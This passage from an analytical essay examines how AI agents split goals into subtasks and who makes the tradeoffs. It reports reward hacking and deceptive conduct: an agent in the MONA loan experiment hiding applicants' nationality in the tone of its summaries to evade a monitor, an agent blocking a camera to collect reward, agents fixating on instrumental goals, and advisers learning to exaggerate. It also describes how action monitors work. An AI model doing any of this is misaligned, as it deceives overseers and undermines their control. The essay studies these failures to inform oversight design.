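Now suppose the agent has learned a slightly wrong score, in which a step at the instrumental goal is worth 5 points instead of −1. The terminal goal is still worth 100, or twenty times as much. The agent compares two policies:

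| | Learned score per step | True score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 105/52 ≈ 2.0 | 99/52 ≈ 1.9 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The learned score is clearly higher for staying, so the agent remains at the instrumental goal forever. Its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The agent values the terminal goal far more than the instrumental one, but it can reach the terminal goal only rarely and can collect points for the instrumental goal at every step. If the average wait in the common state were 10 steps instead of 50, moving on would be worth 105/12 ≈ 8.8 points per step, and the same mistake would do no harm.

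Marklund and colleagues also define how badly a learned score confuses means with ends. Let *r* be the true reward in each state. Let *V* be the state's value, meaning how much reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts in the best way, compared with the long-run average. Apart from differences of scale, the learned score is

(1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

where *β* is the degree of confusion. At 0, the score consists only of the true reward, and at 1 it consists only of what each state leads to. In the example, the instrumental goal has a low reward, but its value is about 95 points higher than the common state's because the terminal goal is one step away. A *β* of just over 0.03 is therefore enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, has this effect if *M* is large enough and *ε* is small enough.

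They also trace the confusion to a common training method in which people compare two short examples of behavior. The method treats their choices as depending only on the rewards within each example, but people also consider what the behavior is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the system learns *V* instead of *r*. The proof assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

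This is a problem for the idea that an executor can easily learn local preferences by asking. Suppose the sessions organiser asks twenty parents to compare two sessions, and most prefer the one with spelling exercises because they expect the exercises to help their children read. Few of them care about the exercises for their own sake. An organiser that treats the exercises as the goal could spend all forty Saturdays on easy ones. Children who learned to read well would stop needing them, so the organiser might even score better by not improving the children's reading.

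Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss in a longer version of their paper. An agent learned its score for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's judgments of how to play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned score rewarded it for being close to the key.

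They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for progressively longer periods. If the AI learned to value each short success for its own sake, it might keep asking for one minute, since a cured patient would provide no more successes. A well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck on a different step of the treatment.

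The proof about small amounts of confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result for future work. It also concerns systems that maximise a learned score, whereas an agent that reads "run spelling exercises so that the children learn to read" has been told that the exercises are the means. The proof doesn't cover how reliably such an agent acts on that information.

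Bounded subtasks provide some protection, because an organiser with forty sessions can't run spelling exercises forever, but it can still waste all forty. If the planner sees a high score in December and orders forty more, the bound has only created a chance for someone to notice the mistake. To notice it, they would have to check whether the children can read, not just whether the parents liked the sessions.

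### Rules in place of knowledge

A planner can also give executors rules so that they don't have to work out what the principal would want. In OneDayAgent, the developers wrote a list of rules that applies to every user's request. Some are just technical advice, such as reloading the data before each new calculation. Others settle tradeoffs, such as the rule that the agent must never continue with a task when it knows that the underlying data are incomplete.

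Someone preparing a tax return would probably welcome that rule, but someone with a meeting in ten minutes might rather have an incomplete table with a warning at the top. They could agree on which figures were missing and still want different things, so the rule contains a value judgment, which the developers made without knowing who the user would be.

OneDayAgent's rules also tell the agent to leave alone anything the user has said not to change. This protects whatever the user thought to mention. But the agent can run any command on the computer, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a confused agent could change system files or install programs unrelated to the request. They recommend running it in an isolated workspace, with a list of permitted commands and required approval for destructive ones.

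Rules like these differ in how much an executor has to know to follow them. The council could give its book buyer any of the following:

| Rule | What the buyer has to know |
|---|---|
| Spend at most $40,000. | The prices |
| Get the librarian's approval before discarding any book. | Which actions count as discarding |
| Never discard anything that would be hard to replace. | Which books are rare, and when another edition is good enough |
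| Avoid side effects that the town wouldn't want. | What the town cares about |

The first two rules protect the town even if the buyer knows nothing about it, but they can be wasteful. If the library has 3,000 worn paperbacks, the librarian could spend days approving their disposal. A fixed limit of $40,000 would also stop the buyer from purchasing a rare collection for $40,100.

The last rule covers almost everything, but it gives the buyer no information about the town. The council could not fix this by telling the buyer to avoid all side effects, because the buyer would then be unable to order anything. Every order takes up shelf space and staff time, and choosing one supplier means that another loses the sale.

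Rules therefore work best against harms that almost every principal would want to prevent and that an executor can recognise from the action itself, such as deleting the only copy of a file. They work less well when the harm depends on what a particular principal cares about. The council could combine a few strict limits with a short statement of what the library is for, and tell the buyer to ask whenever it's unsure. I think that would be better than rules or a statement of purpose alone.

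But the buyer will ask only if it is unsure. Putting shelves in the corner where the sofas are costs little, destroys nothing and breaks none of the first three rules. A buyer that didn't know about the pensioners would have no reason to check with anyone.

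## Can people keep the planning decisions while AI does the subtasks?

Splitting a goal into subtasks can be worthwhile even if it doesn't remove value judgments. If the council weighs books against late evenings and the agents carry out its decision, the town still makes its own tradeoffs, which may be the whole point of splitting the work. This is difficult in practice because the council meets once a month and knows little about book prices or staffing, while the agents work all day and have detailed information on both. The council therefore needs a way to decide without doing all the planning itself.

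### Choosing from a menu

Drexler proposes that AI systems write the plans and people choose one. In his 2019 report, he argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He expects AI systems to take control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But strategies guide actions over long periods, so people have time to consider them. A strategy can also provide for fast responses in advance. For example, American planners have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterstrike.

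The council could similarly decide in January that if the heating fails in a nearby block of flats, the agent may open the library all night and spend up to $2,000 on staff. The agent could then act within minutes on a judgment the council made months before.

Drexler's other reason is that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead, so people would lose little by choosing for themselves. The system would use the Pareto criteria described earlier to drop any plan that is worse than another in some respects and better in none.

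How much this shortens the list depends on how many respects there are. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, and each plan gets an independent random score on each criterion. With two criteria, the agent can sort the plans from best to worst on the first. The plan in place *k* then survives only if it has the best second score among the first *k* plans, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The average number of survivors is therefore

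1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5

A similar calculation works for more criteria:

| Criteria | Average number of surviving plans out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |

The Pareto filter rules out fewer plans as the town cares about more things. Real plans don't have random scores, and a fixed budget weakens the filter further because it can't rule out any division that spends the full $100,000.

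The choice of criteria can also hide a value judgment. If the criteria don't include the pensioners' company, an agent can delete a plan whose only advantage is that it leaves their corner alone, without judging that the pensioners don't matter.

Even with the right criteria, the council won't read 76 plans. Suppose the agent shows three plans to Town B, whose best division was $20,000 for books, $30,000 for opening hours and $50,000 for sessions. All three plans give opening hours $30,000. The first splits the rest into $60,000 for books and $10,000 for sessions, the second into $50,000 and $20,000, and the third into $40,000 and $30,000. The council will pick the third plan and, by the same calculation as before, lose the equivalent of 11% of its budget. The council made the final choice and nobody lied to it, but the agent didn't show it the plan it would have liked best.

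The agent could do better without learning anything about the town's tradeoffs. It could offer an equal three-way split and three plans that each give $60,000 to one subtask and $20,000 to each of the others. Town B would choose the plan that favours sessions and lose 3%. Town A, which cares most about books, would lose 5%. So a menu that covers a wide range can work well even if its writer knows what the town might care about but not how much.

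This supports Drexler's view, at least for a choice with three known aims. A town with twelve aims would need a much longer menu of plans to cover the same range, and most of those plans would also differ in details that the headline figures leave out.

### Advice that tries to be accepted

An agent could also influence the council by how it describes the options. Drexler's solution to this risk depends on what developers train the adviser to achieve.

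Suppose a plan for late evenings would be worth 10 points to the town. The council accepts the plan half the time if the adviser describes it honestly, and 90% of the time if the adviser inflates the attendance forecast. If developers reward the adviser for the results of its advice, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 points for honesty and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for exaggeration, so it will learn to exaggerate. If they instead reward it for how good the results would be if the council accepted the advice, it gets 10 points either way and gains nothing by exaggerating.

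This solves one problem neatly, but someone still has to assign the 10 points. Giving the late evenings a single score means weighing the people who would use them against the people who would have preferred more books. Drexler avoids this by asking advisers for sets of options with different costs, benefits and risks, instead of one recommendation with a score.

He is less confident about the market for advice. If developers succeed by getting people to use their systems, the most popular advisers may be those that write the most appealing messages, just as false news stories can attract the most attention. A council comparing two advisers, for example, may well prefer the one whose plans always sound exciting.

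Drexler also suggests that someone under time pressure could scan a menu and make "a quick, gut choice". The council would keep its authority, but the less time it spent comparing the plans, the more the result would depend on which plans the agent listed and how it described them.

### Approving each step with the long run in mind

People could judge an agent's steps one by one instead of choosing a whole plan. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

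In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward, including rewards from later steps. It can therefore learn a long plan that earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. This is called *reward hacking*, and it is hard to spot when each step looks innocent. Under MONA, the agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

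*rᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*s*, *a*)

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward, and *rᴬ* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

One experiment used simulated loan applications. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality. It then saw only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the loan. Another model monitored the first step and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time.

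With ordinary training, the agent learned to secretly pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asked for $5,000, the agent wrote that the loan was small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The agent then used this difference in tone to make its decision, and the monitor rarely detected it. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

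The agent had no reason to hide a message in the first step, because MONA didn't reward that step for the success of the second. The monitor seems to have mattered less. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and got much the same results. They think the model already tended to leave nationality out.

Farquhar and colleagues write that, almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA will earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would find the best possible plan, and that with an expert's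 estimates it would do at least as well as the expert. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats another of the MONA tests, in which an agent on a grid must push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the box falling in, so a cheating agent can block the camera with one box and then be rewarded for both. When the approval came from a learned model, the agents didn't optimise as well as they could have. They trained for fewer than the roughly one million steps used in the original experiment, and longer training might make them more capable, bring back the cheating or change nothing.

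### Whose foresight is it?

MONA moves the long-run judgment from the agent to the overseer who approves its steps. Suppose an agent proposes to spend three weeks interviewing people who never visit the library. To score this step, the overseer has to estimate what the interviews would reveal and weigh attracting new visitors against making current ones wait.

In the loan experiment, the researchers decided that nationality shouldn't affect the outcome. The agent couldn't have worked this out from the data, since nationality predicted the right answer perfectly.

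But MONA is a training method, so the approvals come before the agent starts work. A town that buys a trained agent gets one that learned from approvals by the developer's staff or by a model standing in for them. Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval to come from hand-written rules, human ratings or another AI system, and in both of their experiments with language models, another language model rated the first step. The developer's staff or their model would then have made the global tradeoffs, instead of the agent or the town. For the town to keep those tradeoffs, the developer would have to use the town's approvals in training, or the council would have to keep approving important steps while the agent works.

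An overseer could also lose control of the judgment by asking for help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine one that uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well each step will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it looked promising. The researchers found a similar problem when they let a fixed AI system finish each application and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to influence that system through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

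They therefore advise approving a step based on whether it seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. This protects the overseer's judgment but also limits the agent to plans the overseer can understand. A council that knows little about libraries would approve only fairly obvious steps and might turn down the interviews.

### Steering by small changes

The council might have no settled priorities to apply, whether it is choosing from a menu or judging a single step. Charles Lindblom thought this was normal. He argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't list and rank all their aims before choosing a policy. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, and find out what they value by choosing among them. He judged a policy good if people agreed on it, even for different reasons. His example was the extension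 of old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals wanted in order to strengthen federal welfare programmes and conservatives wanted in order to reduce union demands for private pensions.

An AI agent could make this approach much easier by working out the consequences of many small changes. Suppose Town A's draft budget is $35,000 for books, $35,000 for opening hours and $30,000 for sessions. The agent repeatedly asks whether the council would like to move $5,000 from one subtask to another. With the weights from the earlier example, the council will agree four times to move money from sessions to books and once to move money from opening hours to books, then refuse every further change. This leaves $60,000 for books, $30,000 for opening hours and $10,000 for sessions, which is the best division for Town A, without anyone having to write down the weights.

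The council still made value judgments, but each was a concrete choice it could discuss in a few minutes. This is close to Christiano's idea of bootstrapping, in which a series of narrow requests leads to a sophisticated plan. It also gives the principal more control over the tradeoffs than having a planner guess how to weight them.

It works here because the council has consistent preferences and each improvement leads towards the best budget. A council of several people may not have consistent preferences even if each member does. Suppose the library has a timetable P and there are three possible revisions, Q, R and S. Three councillors rank them as follows:

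| | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| First councillor | P, S, R, Q |
| Second councillor | Q, P, S, R |
| Third councillor | R, Q, P, S |

The agent first proposes replacing P with Q, and the second and third councillors vote for it. It then proposes replacing Q with R, and the first and third agree. Finally it proposes replacing R with S, and the first and second agree. A majority has approved each change, but all three councillors prefer the original timetable, P, to S. An agent that decided which changes to propose and when to stop could lead this council to any of the four timetables.

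Small steps can also go wrong when everyone agrees, because people may judge each step only against the one before. If the agent suggests closing the library ten minutes earlier each month, with a sensible reason every time, the library will close two hours earlier by the end of the year. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives an example from security monitoring, where each change to the alert threshold can be defensible, although together the changes make the system miss more and more.

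Small mistakes are often easy to correct, as Lindblom's defenders could reply, but someone has to notice them first. The council could require the agent to compare every proposal with January's timetable as well as last month's. In the voting example, a single vote between S and P would reverse the whole sequence. Reversing it wouldn't bring back readers who had stopped coming or money the library had already spent.

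### What happens when people review plans

Keeping a decision on paper is different from making it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes five roles that a user can have. They differ in who does the planning:

| User's role | Who plans |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request |
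| Collaborator | Both, and the user can edit the agent's plan directly |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks for comments and revises its plan |
| Approver | The agent, which shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments |
| Observer | The agent, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer could make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. That supports the hope that people can keep planning decisions as AI improves, since greater capability doesn't force anyone to become an observer. But the "user" in this framework can also be another AI agent, so a book-buying agent might consult its user about every order without ever consulting the town's councillors.

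An approver also has less control than it seems. The agent asks for permission only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, and it may have trouble telling which actions are consequential. In the essay's example, an agent writing a research report chooses the datasets itself and then asks the user to confirm that the report should have bullet points, even though the choice of data probably affects the conclusions more.

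The essay also warns that users who lose interest may approve whatever they see. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a related problem. In the study, 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a multi-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how involved people were at each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary, but people could easily put too much trust in a plan that merely seemed plausible.

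These tasks mostly had right answers, so a careful reviewer could find an error such as the wrong date on a flight booking. A library plan that gives most of the money to books contains no such error, and a councillor who prefers children's sessions might not notice anything to object to. Reviewers who miss factual errors would probably also miss a tradeoff they would have made differently, although the experiment didn't test this.

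The council could make its reviews more useful by asking the agent to describe the best plan it rejected and say who would have preferred it. Comparing the two plans would help the council see tradeoffs that are easy to miss when reading only one.

### Who directs research at AI companies?

AI companies use some of the most capable agents to pursue the open-ended goal of building better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

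Those are very close to the three planning decisions, since they cover what to work on, where the resources go and when to stop. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first category, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

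That is some evidence that people keep the planning decisions, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. The instruction "Spend $60,000 on books" is four words long and results in an order listing 1,500 titles. An agent that wrote only that instruction would have made the most important decision while producing a tiny share of the text.

OpenAI also reports that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This shows that people are still paying attention, but it doesn't show what they did when they intervened. A researcher might have made a planning decision, such as telling the agent that the whole question isn't worth answering, or only fixed a broken file path.

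People may also control a decision without controlling its overall effect. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, one kind of training used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI thinks researchers probably found other uses for it. The new division of computing power came from many smaller decisions that followed the company's choice to restrict one model.

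Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. These are the levels at the top:

- At AL3, the AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
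- At AL4, the AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, the AI could identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaborating or leading, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

So "leads" means that Claude, given a high-level prompt, does most of the splitting, including deciding which experiments to run first and when a result is good enough to report. A person still writes the prompt and can stop the work, and Claude doesn't decide what Anthropic should research. In the library, an agent would be leading in this sense if the council asked it to "improve the children's programme by the summer" and checked in now and then.

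The 26% figure is also little help in judging which decisions matter most. Claude might lead a quarter of the work by handling hundreds of routine tasks, while people make the few choices that determine what the next model will be like. In another project, a person might do most of the work on an experiment that Claude suggested.

Both companies measured themselves. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether its agents succeeded and warns that its methods are preliminary. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Both have reasons to appear fast-moving and in control. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. Those evaluators would be much better placed to find out who makes the choices.

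### Too many actions to approve

People can't review every step when agents work at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked each action before it happened. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

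This may be a good way to catch dangerous behavior, which is what Anthropic designed it for, but it wouldn't catch a harmless action that served the wrong priority. If one of the library's agents spent $300 on crime novels when the council would rather have spent it on picture books, a security monitor wouldn't stop the purchase.

OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which still leaves people some time to look at each agent's results. The ratio could get much higher. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 employees do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would have to direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do today. Anthropic believes it is already on this path, and human code review has become its new bottleneck.

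A manager can direct 1,000 people only by letting other managers make most of the planning decisions. The 100 employees would probably do the same with AI agents and keep only the broadest choices for themselves.

### When one task contains its own plan

The tasks AI systems can complete are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites tests by METR, a research organisation, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

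Suppose the library project contains 2,000 hours of work, and a person chooses each new task when the last one ends. The number of choices then depends on how long the tasks are:

| Length of each task | Choices for a person |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 |
| 16 hours | 125 |
| 160 hours | About 12 |

The person always chooses the subtasks, however long they are. But with the longest ones, the person makes only about one choice a month, and the agent makes the planning decisions within each bounded subtask. It chooses smaller subtasks, divides its effort among them and stops when it thinks the result is good enough.

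It isn't necessarily a loss if people make fewer choices. Most of the 2,000 were probably about things like which spreadsheet to update first. Agents may also become better planners than people where one step is clearly better for a given aim. But an agent could be excellent at such choices and still lack information about whether a town would rather have the late evening or the children's session.

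A task's length is therefore a poor guide to whether people can safely hand it over. An agent could spend a month correcting errors in the library's catalogue without facing a global tradeoff, but it could face one in the first ten minutes of writing a timetable. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can accurately evaluate. In the town's case, each task should also end, or at least pause, where the next choice depends on what the town cares about.

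The agent would often have to recognise that point itself, because nobody can predict where every tradeoff will come up in a month of work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open question even for the least autonomous agents, which are supposed to leave preference-based choices to the user. An agent may not notice that it has reached such a choice, just as the book buyer saw no reason to ask about the pensioners' corner.

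Suppose the council asks an agent for an autumn timetable, which would take a person two days. The agent finds that the children's sessions and a language class for recent immigrants both need the large room on Saturday mornings. An agent that recognised the tradeoff would send the council two timetables and ask which it preferred. Another agent might treat the clash as a scheduling problem, give the room to the larger group and move the language class to Tuesday afternoon, when most of its students are at work. The council would then receive one timetable with no clashes and would probably approve it.
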